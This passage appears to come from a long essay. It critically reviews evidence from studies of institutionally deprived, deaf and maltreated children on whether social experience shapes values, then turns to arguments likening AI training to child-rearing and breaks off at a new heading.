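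A researcher who adjusts for IQ is in effect comparing deprived children with other children of the same IQ. The adjustment removes the 6 points of empathy lost through lower IQ and leaves a difference of 4. Deprivation's full effect on empathy is still 10 points, because deprivation also caused the drop in IQ.

That conclusion depends on what lowered the children's IQ, so it could be badly wrong. The table is based on the assumption that a lack of social input caused the direct loss of 4 points.

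| Cause of the 12-point loss of IQ | Empathy lost through IQ because of missing social input | Total empathy lost because of missing social input |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conversation | 6 | 10 |
| Half missing conversation, half hunger | 3 | 7 |
| Hunger | 0 | 4 |

The adjusted figure of 4 is therefore right only if something other than missing social input, such as hunger, lowered IQ.

In real institutions, cognitive delay probably had more than one cause. ERA linked low weight on arrival to low IQ, and Wade and colleagues consider a lack of social and cognitive stimulation a core cause of the cognitive difficulties that follow deprivation. Adjusting for IQ therefore probably removes some of the effect of missing social input, but nobody knows how much.

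A second problem arises when something unmeasured affects both IQ and empathy. Suppose each point of IQ really adds 0.2 points of empathy, but exposure to alcohol before birth has lowered both in some children. Children with low IQs will then have less empathy partly because of the alcohol, and the researcher may see a difference of 0.5 points of empathy per point of IQ.

| Path | Researcher's estimate | True effect |
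|---|---|---|
| Through IQ | 12 × 0.5 = 6 | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 |
| Direct | 4 | 7.6 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

This can happen even if alcohol harmed equally many children in both groups. A deprived child with an IQ of 88 may have lost 12 points to deprivation. A child with the same IQ from an ordinary family must have lost those points for another reason, possibly alcohol. Matching on IQ therefore compares deprived children with a group in which alcohol has done more harm than usual, which makes the direct effect of deprivation look too small. Randomly assigning children to deprivation would not solve the problem, because their IQs would not be randomly assigned.

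An unreliable IQ test can cause the opposite error. If random errors on the test reduced the apparent value of each IQ point from 0.5 to 0.4, the researcher would attribute only 4.8 points to IQ instead of 6, and would estimate the direct effect as 5.2 instead of 4.

### Understanding of minds and self-control in the Romanian adoptees

The ERA researchers used mediation analysis to test whether two cognitive problems explained the children's deprivation-specific patterns. *Do Theory of Mind and Executive Function Deficits Underlie the Adverse Outcomes* (Colvert, Rutter and colleagues, 2008) reports on tests the children took at age 11. The researchers measured *theory of mind*, the ability to understand what other people think, feel and intend, with the Strange Stories test, in which children interpret what characters mean or intend. They measured executive function with the Stroop test,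 in which a child might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink instead of reading the word.

The Romanian adoptees did worse than the UK adoptees on both tests, especially if they had spent more than six months in an institution. Low scores on both were associated with quasi-autism, disinhibited behaviour, and inattention and overactivity. But the results of the mediation analysis differed for each problem.

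| Problem | Did the test scores help to explain its link with deprivation? |
|---|---|
| Quasi-autism | Yes, for both theory of mind and executive function |
| Inattention and overactivity | Possibly in part, for executive function |
| Disinhibited behaviour | Probably not, for either |

The result for quasi-autism is less informative than it looks, because the Strange Stories test may partly measure quasi-autism itself rather than a cause of it. Difficulty in understanding other people is part of what makes behaviour look autistic, and psychologists devised the test with autistic people in mind. Quasi-autism could also cause this difficulty, since children who avoid conversation, or do not follow it, have fewer chances to learn about other people's minds. The researchers had identified quasi-autism years before they gave these tests.

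The result for disinhibited behaviour matters more to the dispute, because it suggests that difficulty reading people and poor self-control do not fully explain why the children approached strangers. But the Stroop test is a rather artificial measure of self-control, and a poor measure can hide a real mediator. By contrast, Gorter, Helder and colleagues assessed internationally adopted children four times and found that poor inhibitory control, but not the children's attachment environment, explained the link between early deprivation and disinhibited behaviour. It remains unclear how much of this behaviour comes from impulsiveness.

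Poor understanding of other minds also does not seem to follow automatically from a harsh childhood. *A Systematic Review of the Relationship Between Maltreatment and Mentalization* (Kerr-Davis, Westlake and colleagues, 2026) notes that two earlier reviews of maltreated children found only ambiguous evidence of a link with theory of mind. If adversity in general were enough to cause the deficit, we would expect a clearer link. This makes it more plausible that the Romanian adoptees' low scores resulted from the lack of a particular experience, such as conversation.

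Timing also counts against low IQ as the main explanation. If low IQ sustained the social problems, they should have eased as IQ recovered, but autistic symptoms and disinhibited behaviour lasted into adulthood. Early delay might still have had lasting social consequences, for example if other children rejected a child at six and the child never regained their trust. But this would explain loneliness better than friendliness to strangers.

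### The adult brain scans

The brain scans mentioned earlier are a real example of an effect divided between two paths. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* compared 67 Romanian adoptees who had lived in institutions with 21 UK adoptees, all in their twenties. The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.6% smaller on average. Each extra month of deprivation was associated with a brain 3 cubic centimetres (0.27%) smaller. At that rate, someone with the sample's longest stay in an institution (41 months) would have a brain about 10% smaller than someone with the shortest (three months).

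The researchers then estimated how much of the group differences in IQ and ADHD symptoms passed through brain volume.

| Outcome | Total difference | Through brain volume | By other paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 11.4 points lower | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| ADHD symptoms | 2.9 points higher | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The division of the IQ loss between brain volume and other paths is very uncertain because the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the loss through brain volume runs from 1.7 to 11.5 points. For the other paths it runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 3.5, so brain volume could explain very little of the IQ difference or all of it. The researchers also measured brain volume and IQ at about the same age, so they could not check whether the change in the brain came first.

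Brain size does not seem to explain the social problems. In this sample, the Romanian adoptees did not have significantly more autistic symptoms than the UK adoptees, and brain volume did not significantly mediate any difference. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, since autistic symptoms were more common among the Romanian adoptees in the full study. They did not test whether brain volume mediated disinhibited behaviour. But brain volume fell steadily with each month spent in an institution, whereas the adoptees' problems at ages 11 and 15 rose sharply after about six months in an institution and increased little with longer stays. If a smaller brain caused the social problems, the two would probably follow a more similar pattern.

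A small brain also cannot show that the original cause was social. Adolescents born extremely prematurely have smaller brains and lower IQs too, and in one study brain volume explained about 30% of their IQ deficit. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* cites this as evidence that quite different early harms can affect the brain in similar ways.

NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Severe childhood deprivation has longstanding impacts on brain size in adulthood* (2020), an announcement of the results, describes them as unaffected by level of nutrition. This goes further than the paper. The researchers adjusted for the children's weight on arrival but had no record of what they ate.

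Part of the right temporal lobe was larger in the Romanian adoptees than expected from their overall brain size, and adoptees with a larger volume there had fewer symptoms of ADHD. So the brain may have partly compensated for the earlier harm.

### Learning and friendship in the Bucharest trial

The Bucharest trial offers a better way to test whether cognitive delay causes social problems, because researchers can see whether foster care improved both. *Effects of early psychosocial deprivation on the development of memory* gives the trial's first results on cognitive skills other than IQ. School-age children who had lived in institutions did worse than other children on visual memory and executive functions. At first, the foster care and care-as-usual groups did not differ significantly on any of these tests. Foster care predicted better scores on one measure of executive function only after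 the researchers adjusted for birth weight, head size and time spent in institutions early in life.

In *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018) studied a more basic kind of thinking, associative learning, in the same children at about age 12. Associative learning means learning which events go together, such as crying and a carer arriving. A baby whose cries bring nobody has fewer chances to learn that its actions have predictable results.

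The children played two computer games. In one, they pressed a key as a cartoon piñata swung into range, and could win up to four stars towards a prize. The researchers measured how much more accurate the children were when they could win four stars than when they could win none. In the other game, they pressed keys to match numbers on the screen. The numbers came in random order in some rounds and in a repeating sequence of ten in others, so a child who learned the sequence would do better in the repeating rounds.

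The foster care group improved more than the care-as-usual group when a larger reward was available, and did about as well as children who had never lived in an institution. The foster care group also learned the number sequence better than the care-as-usual group, but not as well as the never-institutionalized children. Because children were randomly assigned to foster care or care as usual, this is good evidence that care in the early years affects learning.

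Foster care had no such benefit for the children's social lives. Teachers rated each child's relationships with other children on a scale from 1 to 4, covering acceptance, exclusion and bullying. The average was 3.23 in the foster care group, 3.22 in the care-as-usual group and 3.71 among children who had never lived in an institution.

Sheridan and colleagues nonetheless report that foster care improved these relationships indirectly. Children who learned the number sequence better had better relationships, and foster care had improved that learning. Statisticians accept that an indirect effect can exist when the total effect is close to zero, but only if something cancels it out:

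total effect (about 0) = indirect benefit through learning + direct effect

If the indirect benefit was real, foster care must have harmed the children's relationships by about as much in some other way, and it's hard to think how. Sheridan and colleagues suggest that friendships depend on many other things, including exposures before birth, which might explain why foster care did not improve them overall. But such exposures could also have made some children both slower to learn patterns and harder to get on with. The researchers assigned foster care at random but could not do the same with learning ability, so an unmeasured common cause could again explain the link between learning and relationships.

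The mediation result also depended on who rated the children, appearing in the teachers' ratings but in the carers' ratings only after the researchers controlled for depression. The simplest interpretation is that foster care improved associative learning without improving friendships. That counts against slow associative learning as the main cause of the children's difficulties with peers. However, better learning may take longer than 12 years to change how a child gets on with others, or other cognitive skills may matter more. For example, in *Global deficits in executive functioning are transdiagnostic mediators*, Wade, Zeanah and colleagues attribute part of the psychiatric risk among BEIP's adolescents to poor executive functions.

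### Deaf children who learned to sign late

To separate the effects of missing conversation from those of hunger and neglect, researchers would need children who had enough food and a loving family but little conversation. Many deaf children of hearing parents nearly fit this description. Their parents often cannot sign well enough to discuss anything out of sight, such as what somebody thinks or remembers, and many of the children are *late signers*, who learn to sign only when they start school. *Native signers* are deaf children who grow up with a fluent signer at home, usually a deaf parent, so they can take part in conversation from the beginning.

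*Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism* (Peterson and Siegal, 2000) reviews 11 studies of deaf children's understanding of false beliefs. In one of Peterson and Siegal's own studies, only 35% of 26 late signers aged eight to 13 passed a test that most hearing children pass by four or five. In another, 89% of native signers passed but only 46% of late signers did, although only about nine of the children were native signers. A Scottish study, in which nearly all the deaf children came from hearing families, found pass rates of 17% at about age six, 10% at ten and 60% at 15.

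Late signers might have failed the false-belief test because they did not understand the question. Peterson and Siegal therefore compared it with a very similar test about a photograph. The researcher photographs a scene and then changes the scene, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Late signers did better on this test than on the false-belief test. They could evidently follow a question about something that no longer matched reality, so their difficulty was mainly with understanding thoughts.

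*Signposts to Development* (Woolfe, Want and Siegal, 2002) reduced the need for language further by using pictures. In one picture, a boy is fishing and reeds hide the end of his line. The child lifts a flap and sees that the boy has caught a boot. The child then chooses which of four small pictures belongs in the boy's thought bubble. The right answer is a fish. Each child did two such tasks.

| Group | Average age | Average score out of 2 |
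|---|---|---|
| Deaf native signers | 5.9 years | 1.42 |
| Deaf late signers | 6.8 years | 0.34 |
| Hearing four-year-olds | 4.3 years | 1.30 |
| Hearing three-year-olds | 3.6 years | 0.35 |

The late signers did about as well as hearing children half their age. Poor grammar does not explain this. Among 24 deaf children with similar scores on a test of British Sign Language, the native signers averaged 1.58 and the late signers 0.17. The late signers did about as well as the native signers on a test of spatial reasoning. This makes a general intellectual delay unlikely, although children of hearing parents sometimes become deaf through illnesses that can also affect the brain. In a second experiment, Woolfe and colleagues took executive function into account and found that late signers still did worse.

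Even adults can have difficulty understanding false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, studied adults and adolescents in Nicaragua who used a new and still developing sign language. Some had learned an early, simple form of it, while others used a richer form with signs for "know" and "think". According to Scientific American, participants saw a series of pictures in which a boy moves another boy's toy while its owner is out of the room, and chose the picture that should come next. Those who knew the richer form were more likely to choose the picture in which the owner looks where he left the toy.

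Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested deaf adults who had lived for more than 25 years with little or no exposure to any language. The adults could work out what another person sees, but showed limited understanding of false beliefs. Decades of watching other people had apparently not been enough to develop that understanding. However, *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023) questions whether failure on false-belief tasks is good enough evidence of a deficit in understanding minds.

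On the usual interpretation, these studies are good evidence that missing one social input can delay one social ability in a child who has enough food and a family. They also weaken the case that the missing input is a consistent carer, at least for this ability, because most late signers had one. The adoptees from institutions who failed Tarullo and Gunnar's test may likewise have had too few conversations, whether or not they also needed a consistent carer.

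But the false-belief test measures an ability, whether a child can predict where the doll will look for her ball, and not whether the child wants her to find it. A child who passes could use that understanding to help her or to hide the ball better, and Peterson and Siegal say it makes trickery and deceit possible as well as empathy. A late signer who fails may be willing to help, yet not tell the doll that someone has moved her ball, because the child doesn't realize that the doll doesn't know.

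## Whether the measured outcomes concern values

Like the false-belief test, most outcome measures in studies of deprived children record what a child can do or does, not what the child cares about. The argument about values requires *value-relevant outcomes*, meaning measures of what a person cares about or believes is right.

| Outcome | What researchers recorded | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
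| IQ, language, memory and executive functions | Test scores | Ability |
| Understanding of false beliefs | Predictions about what a character will do | Ability |
| Disinhibited behaviour | Adults' reports that a child approaches strangers | Behaviour |
| Conduct problems | Reports of lying, stealing and fighting | Behaviour |
| Difficulties with other children | Ratings of acceptance, exclusion and bullying | Behaviour, partly that of the other children |
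| Irritability and emotional problems | Reports of moods | Feelings |
| Callous-unemotional traits | Ratings of guilt, empathy and concern for others | Motives |

Behaviour can be evidence of motives only if other explanations are unlikely. Callous-unemotional traits come closest to the character Bowlby called affectionless, so they are the obvious outcome to check for an effect on values.

### Callous-unemotional traits in the Bucharest trial

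In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) studied 95 of the 136 children whom the BEIP team had randomly assigned to foster care or care as usual, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. When the children were nearly 13, carers rated them on the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, which has 24 statements, each scored from 0 to 3.

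Children who had lived in institutions had higher scores than those who had not. They were not randomly assigned to institutions, so the difference could reflect prior disability, hunger or stress. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more informative, but its result depends on how one analyses the scores. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023), a review of 22 studies, reports that the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on the full scale. But children in the care-as-usual group were 7.20 times as likely to score above the researchers' cut-off of two standard deviations over the sample's average.

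Both results can be true, because foster care could have prevented a few extreme cases without clearly changing the average. If seven of 48 children in usual care scored above the cut-off and only one of 47 in foster care did, the rates would differ by a factor of about seven, but the six extra high scorers would raise the usual-care group's average by only about 0.3 standard deviations. With groups of this size, a difference below about 0.4 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from chance.

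The same example shows why the ratio is unreliable. If one child in each group had scored slightly differently, making the counts six and two, the ratio would have fallen from about seven to about three. The real counts were probably small too. On a normal curve, only about 2% of people score more than two standard deviations above the average, or about three of the 145 children. Callousness scores often have a longer upper tail than a normal curve, so more children may have scored that high, but probably still only a handful.

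The cut-off also came from the sample itself and does not mark a known boundary between ordinary and harmful callousness. A slightly higher or lower cut-off might have given a different result. Pasalich and colleagues also report that a history of institutional care did not predict which children scored above it. This fits poorly with the claim that early deprivation produces extreme callousness, although with so few high scorers the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

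Foster care reduced the traits significantly among boys, but its effect was weaker among girls. Boys tend to score higher on questionnaires of this kind, so they may have had more room to improve. However, dividing the 95 children by sex and assigned group leaves about two dozen in each cell, too few to estimate the difference between the sexes reliably. If the difference is real, anyone who thinks human values depend on early care must explain why girls' concern for others depended on it less.

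### Response to distress in the Bucharest trial

According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers filmed children with their carers at 30 and 42 months to assess the carers' warmth and how they responded to the children's distress. Among boys, carers' response to distress statistically mediated the effect of foster care on callous-unemotional traits, but their warmth did not.

This fits one version of the social explanation, in which a toddler who falls over and gets help learns that somebody notices pain and does something about it, and may come to treat other people's pain in the same way. The researchers judged the carers from video and scored the traits from a questionnaire about nine years later, so a foster parent who described everything favourably could have improved the child's score without affecting the judgement of the care.

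However, the carers' responsiveness was not randomly assigned, and the children may have influenced it. A boy who hides his distress at three gives his carer less to respond to, and may still seem unemotional at twelve. His temperament would then explain both his carer's responsiveness in the video and his score on the questionnaire.

The contrast with warmth is also less clear than it sounds. Warm carers are often responsive too, so a small sample gives little power to separate the effects of the two. Two measures can have similar effects even if one reaches statistical significance and the other just misses it. To test responsiveness directly, researchers would have to randomly assign foster parents either to training in responding to distress or to equally attentive training in something else.

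### The same traits in the Romanian adoptees

Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, used the same questionnaire in ERA, shortly after the assessment at age 15. Parents gave usable answers about 135 young people, and 117 young people gave usable answers about themselves. The researchers counted the highest-scoring fifth as having high callous-unemotional traits.

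Parents' and children's ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.57. The parents' average rating was 26, above the cutoff of 21 that other researchers have suggested for elevated traits. The young people's average was 20, below the suggested cutoff of 24 for self-reports. Teenagers may not notice or admit that they are cold, but parents cannot see guilt directly, and knowing their children's histories may have influenced their ratings.

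Time in institutions did not differ significantly between high and low scorers (*p* = 0.08). Kumsta and colleagues nonetheless conclude that institutional deprivation can produce these traits. The lack of a significant association with length of stay does not support that conclusion, but it is not strong evidence against it, because many of ERA's other outcomes rose once stays reached about six months and then changed little with longer stays.

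High scorers differed more clearly in general ability. Those who scored high on their parents' ratings had an average IQ of 89, compared with 98 for the rest, and more of them had ADHD. Some statements in the questionnaire concern trying hard and doing things well, so a teenager who cannot concentrate on homework can be scored as more uncaring. Others concern showing feelings, so a reserved teenager who cares a great deal about other people can also be scored that way.

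Other ERA analyses summarised by Pasalich and colleagues raise the same doubt. Among adoptees with at least six months of deprivation, those with a deprivation-specific pattern had higher scores than the rest, but only when parents answered the questionnaire. High scores were associated with quasi-autism and disinhibited behaviour, but not with cognitive impairment. If a mother mistakes her son's autistic difficulties for a lack of empathy, her answers record an already known social difficulty as if it were a separate one.

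In ERA, most of the young people who scored high on traits of not caring about others did not have conduct disorder, although one would expect such people to treat others worse. By the parents' ratings, 19 of the 22 high scorers with a full psychiatric assessment had no conduct disorder, and by the young people's own ratings, 24 of 25 had none. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that supportive adoptive families may have kept the traits from leading to bad behaviour, or that the traits have a different origin in these young people than in most. In the Bucharest trial, however, children with higher scores had more symptoms of conduct disorder. This might be because most of them had grown up in worse circumstances than the adoptees.

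Pasalich and colleagues describe another way the scores could mislead. Some children with high scores seem to react weakly to other people's distress from early on, partly for genetic reasons. Others react strongly but have learned to switch off their feelings after abuse, neglect or violence. These children may care about other people's suffering but look callous because they find distress hard to bear. A questionnaire total does not distinguish them from the first group.

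### Callousness among children in other kinds of care

Half the studies in the 2023 review were about foster care or care by relatives, mostly in rich countries, and only about a quarter were about institutions. On average, children in care had higher levels of callous-unemotional or psychopathic traits than published norms. Most studies that compared them with other children also found higher levels in the children in care. Two studies, one of them ERA, measured time in care, and neither found an association between it and these traits.

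Hunger may not explain the review's findings, because these children mostly had enough food. But many had been abused or neglected before they entered care, and their parents may have passed on a tendency to callousness. None of the studies measured the traits before the children entered care, and most did not control for other behavioural problems, which may be what adults notice when they rate a child as callous. Some results conflict with the idea that neglect makes people callous. In a study of young women who had been in foster care in Canada, parental neglect predicted low psychopathic traits.

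One small study in the review, of 20 children with attachment problems, is relevant to whether friendliness to strangers is related to values. All 15 children who had both reactive attachment disorder and disinhibited social engagement disorder also had marked callous-unemotional traits, while none of the five with only the disinhibited disorder did. Going off with strangers therefore does not imply indifference to other people. The study provides less evidence about reactive attachment disorder, because clinicians diagnose it partly from a lack of emotional response, which is also one of the callous-unemotional traits.

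The only other trial in the review gave teenagers in foster care a six-week course in compassion. Their ratings of their own callousness did not improve significantly more than those of teenagers on the waiting list. A short course at 14 is a weak test of whether years of care matter. The trial also lost the parents' ratings through an error in data collection.

### Trust in other people

Games with real rewards avoid some of the problems of questionnaires, because researchers observe what children do instead of asking adults for their impressions. In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Pitula, Wenner and colleagues (2016) compared 53 young people adopted from institutions, at an average age of about one, with 33 raised in their birth families. The participants were about 13 when they played.

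In each turn, a player could keep some coins or share them with a different anonymous peer, who might return a larger number or nothing. In some blocks of turns most peers returned more coins, and in others most did not. The players also played a computerised lottery with the same choices and odds. A child who dislikes risk should avoid the peers and the lottery equally, so a difference between the child's choices in the two shows how the child treats people in particular.

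Pitula and colleagues report that the non-adopted players tended to share more with peers than they put into the lottery, and kept sharing even after peers had let them down. The adoptees, especially those adopted after their first birthday, shared less with peers than they put into the lottery, and quickly changed how much they shared when peers' behaviour changed.

A little algebra helps to show what this means. Let *p* be the chance that a player thinks a peer will reciprocate, *q* the chance that the player thinks the lottery will pay, and *r* the number of coins to be won. Let *m* stand for anything else the player gets from sharing, such as pleasure in being generous or the feeling that it would be rude to refuse. Then:

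value of sharing with a peer = *pr* + *m*

value of entering the lottery = *qr*

difference = (*p* − *q*)*r* + *m*

A player who did not care about other people would have an *m* of zero and, if they expected equal odds, would treat peers and the lottery alike. The adoptees preferred the lottery, which indifference to others cannot explain on its own. Either they expected peers to be less reliable than the lottery, which is a belief, or they especially disliked being let down by a person, which would make *m* negative.

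Suppose a player can keep two coins or share them for a chance of getting four back. Someone interested only in coins should share if that chance is above one half. A girl who thinks 60% of her peers will reciprocate would share, and a boy who thinks only 40% will reciprocate would keep his coins. Both want only coins, but they have different expectations of other children. If the boy also valued generosity at half a coin, sharing would be worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.1 coins to him, so he would share even with the same expectations.

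The adoptees' quick changes also look like changes in belief. Each peer was new, so withholding coins could not punish the one who had just cheated, and was useful only as a guess about how the next peer would behave. Pitula and colleagues suggest that the adoptees may even have made more accurate decisions about trust than the other players.

The non-adopted players' persistence is harder to explain by beliefs and may reflect values. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust versus Rationality* that people trust strangers in economic games partly because they follow a norm, not only because they expect to profit. The non-adopted players may have felt that they ought to give a new peer the benefit of the doubt. If so, the adoptees may have felt this less strongly, and the two groups would differ in a norm as well as a belief. The game does not show how much the norm and the belief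 each contributed, but researchers could find out by asking players before each turn how many peers out of ten they expected to reciprocate.

Surveys of trust mostly measure beliefs too. *Trust in adolescence*, a review of trust research, quotes the standard question from the World Values Survey, which is whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. A kind person who grew up among thieves could sincerely give the second answer.

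Distrust can have causes other than a missing carer. Mell (2020), in *Early life adversity is associated with diminished social trust in adults*, describes a natural experiment in Germany after the Second World War, when each of the four occupation zones set its own food rations every month. Childhood conditions in that period affected how much people trusted others as adults. The rations applied to whole populations, including children living with their parents, so the research cannot be about orphanages alone.

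Losing a parent does not always reduce trust either. In *The Effect of Social Exclusion on Trust Among Youth Orphaned by HIV/AIDS*, orphans chose to trust in 64% to 76% of turns, depending on whether other players had just excluded them from a game. Other young people chose to trust in 56% to 58% of turns. Many of these orphans had presumably known their parents, so their loss differed from never having had a lasting carer.

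### Cooperation among maltreated children

If harsh early experience weakened children's concern for others, those children should contribute less when a group depends on everyone's generosity. *Getting less than their fair share* (Keil, Perren and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 329 German children and teenagers aged 9 to 16, 99 of whom had been maltreated. Most had not lived in institutions.

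The participants played a computer game about pizza. In each round, three players had nine slices each and decided how many to bring to school for a shared plate. A teacher added one slice for every two on the plate, and everyone got an equal share of the total. If all three brought everything, each ended with 13.5 slices. But a player got back only half a slice for every slice contributed, so each player did best by bringing nothing. A player who brought all nine slices while the others brought none ended with 4.5, and the others ended with 13.5 each.

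The participants thought they were playing with other children online, but the computer controlled the other two players. Both played generously in the first four rounds and selfishly in the next four. In the last four, one played generously and the other selfishly.

The maltreated children contributed more in the game than the others, whether their partners were generous, selfish or mixed. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for psychiatric symptoms, problems with other children, family income and the parents' education. Yet on a questionnaire, adults and the children themselves reported more conduct problems in the maltreated group. Researchers using only the questionnaire would have concluded that maltreatment made children less considerate, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the game alone.

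However, more generous behaviour need not mean more concern for others. Keil and colleagues suggest that maltreated children may give more to avoid hostility from strangers, which could have been a sensible strategy at home. They may also give out of guilt, since children whose parents are often distressed may feel responsible for putting things right. Carelessness or a lack of interest in the game is a less likely explanation, because the maltreated children adjusted to changes in their partners' behaviour about as much as the others did.

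The adoptees in the trust game shared less than other children, and the maltreated children in the pizza game shared more. Life in an institution may have different effects from maltreatment in a family. The games also differed. The pizza players met the same partners four times in a row, which gave them a reason to build a good relationship, while the adoptees met a new peer every turn. Researchers could separate these two explanations by having both groups play both games.

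### Moral judgement

The natural way to study a moral norm is to ask people to judge an action. In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018) did this with adolescents raised in institutions. They wrote that no earlier study had assessed moral evaluation in such adolescents.

These adolescents condemned accidental harm more than others did, so they seem to have learned the rule against hurting others but applied it too broadly. Baez and colleagues note that moral judgement depends partly on theory of mind. To excuse a girl who gives her friend nuts without knowing about his allergy, one must consider her ignorance as well as the harm. Adolescents from institutions may therefore have judged accidents harshly because they had the difficulty understanding other people's beliefs that the false-belief test detects. The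 difference in moral judgement would then reflect a difference in ability. It could also reflect a real difference in norms, if staff in an institution punish children for breakages and spills without asking what they intended.

Another standard method is the *moral/conventional task*. Psychologists ask a child whether it is wrong to hit someone and whether it is wrong to wear pyjamas to school, then whether each would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most children say that hitting would still be wrong but that the pyjamas would be fine. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) question how general this pattern is, but note that researchers have used the task widely, both to study how moral understanding develops and to look for deficits in clinical groups.

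This task would suit children from institutions well because it separates moral norms from obedience. A child who has lived under a strict timetable may know every rule but think that all of them depend on the staff. But a normal result would show only that the child regards some rules as moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* stresses that distinguishing moral judgements from prudential, religious or legal ones is different from deciding whether a judgement is true or justified.

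The ERA and BEIP results described so far do not include what participants believed was right or wrong, whether they thought it fair to divide things equally, or what they would give up for somebody else. Pasalich and colleagues found very little research on what helps children in care develop empathy and kindness, even though many of these children have ordinary levels of both. A conclusion about human values in general would need evidence on honesty, fairness, loyalty and much else, and ratings of guilt and empathy cover only part of that, indirectly.

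### Adding social contact in Germany

Better evidence on sharing comes from children who were not severely deprived. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) describes a mentoring trial in Bonn and Cologne. Researchers recruited families with children aged about seven to nine and invited those with a low income, little education or a single parent to take part. They randomly selected 212 of the 590 eligible children to be offered a mentor and used the other 378 as a control group.

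The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, who typically spent one afternoon a week with a child, cooking, playing, visiting a museum or talking. The pairs met 23 times on average, for about 92 hours in total. The children kept their homes, schools and parents, so the trial changed their social contact but left most other things the same.

The researchers measured *prosociality*, a tendency to help and trust others, in three ways.

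| Measure | What the child or mother did | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | In three games, the child divided tokens worth toys with an unknown child | Motive or norm |
| Trust | The child rated three statements such as "One can trust other people" | Belief |
| Everyday kindness | The mother rated how considerate and helpful the child was | Behaviour |

The altruism games are the most relevant to values. In a *dictator game*, one player decides how to divide something and the other receives it, so the decision doesn't require trusting the other player. The recipients were real children in Bonn, Cologne and Togo, and the researchers delivered their toys through charities. On average, children gave away 39% of their tokens before exchanging the rest for toys.

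After the mentoring year, children offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the three measures combined. Only 74% of them got one. If the offer did nothing for the others, the effect of having a mentor was about 0.27 / 0.74 = 0.37 standard deviations. Altruism improved significantly (*p* < 0.05) and the improvement in trust was borderline (*p* = 0.05), but the mothers' ratings did not clearly change (*p* = 0.27). The offer closed the gap between these children and a comparison group from better-off families. The benefit remained two years later, when 509 of the 607 children assessed after the mentoring took part again.

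Random assignment makes it likely that the mentors caused the change. Inheritance could explain why generous mothers tend to have generous children, but not this effect, because the mentors were not related to the children. The interviewers did not know who had a mentor, and the mothers, who did know, reported the weakest effect. The main remaining doubt is that children who had spent a year with a friendly student may have wanted to look generous in front of another friendly adult. The benefit lasted when the interviewers changed, but the children could have wanted to please the new ones too.

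Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40% of the effect to contact with a very prosocial role model and another 20% to more intense social interaction, such as conversation and games. They assigned mentors at random but did not randomize how generous or talkative each mentor was with each child, so this division is as uncertain as the one between warmth and responsiveness in Bucharest.

The trial is the most direct evidence here that social input can change how much children give to others, without a change in nutrition or a rescue from neglect. But it does not show that children need such input to care about others at all, because children without mentors also gave tokens away. The extra contact made a moderate difference to a motive they already had, and this does not show how children would develop with no such input.

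The timing also fits poorly with the claim that a carer in infancy is essential. The mentors started when the children were about eight and met them once a week for a year. If so brief a relationship can increase sharing at that age, at least part of children's generosity does not depend on a bond formed in the first few years. This leaves open whether the same is true of children who never formed such a bond. A dictator game with the two randomly assigned groups from Bucharest would be a better way to study that than asking carers how callous the children seem.

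## What an argument about AI can and cannot take from this evidence

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes compare training an AI system to raising a child. If children need certain social experiences to develop human values, an AI system may seem to need something similar. Most recent discussion concerns language models, programs that learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers call this first stage *pretraining*. In *post-training*, they train the model further to act as a helpful assistant.

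### Training as a kind of upbringing

In *Nature &lt; Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagines an AI with a childhood like a human one in every way that matters, perhaps with a loving mother and other children to play with. He expects most people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to think that the result would still be an alien kind of mind. He disagrees, because he thinks nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (the hardware, learning algorithm and network design) in a sufficiently capable AI.

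His main reason is that few kinds of mind work well. Competent systems therefore tend to form similar concepts, as when different image-recognition programs all develop detectors for curves. Values are made of concepts, so he expects the same pressure to shape values. He thinks a civilisation of octopuses that invented modern AI would have reasonably human values by then, because it would have had to cooperate on a huge scale to get there. But this pressure may act too slowly to stop a powerful AI from killing people. He concludes that alignment researchers should behave like good parents and adapt the methods that help children become kind and wise.

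However, two learners can share a concept and want opposite things. Both chess players understand what the white king is, but only one wants to protect it. Viteri also admits he has not shown that large-scale cooperation amounts to having human values, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik makes a more cautious comparison. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik writes that parents and other carers already face an alignment problem, because they have to bring up independent, intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. She suggests that studying how carers manage this might help with AI. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that people are a neglected source of evidence about alignment. People are the only generally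 intelligent learners available for study, and many grow up to care about others, so it is worth asking how that happens.

Studies of deprived children look like obvious evidence for such views.

### A chess program in a loving home

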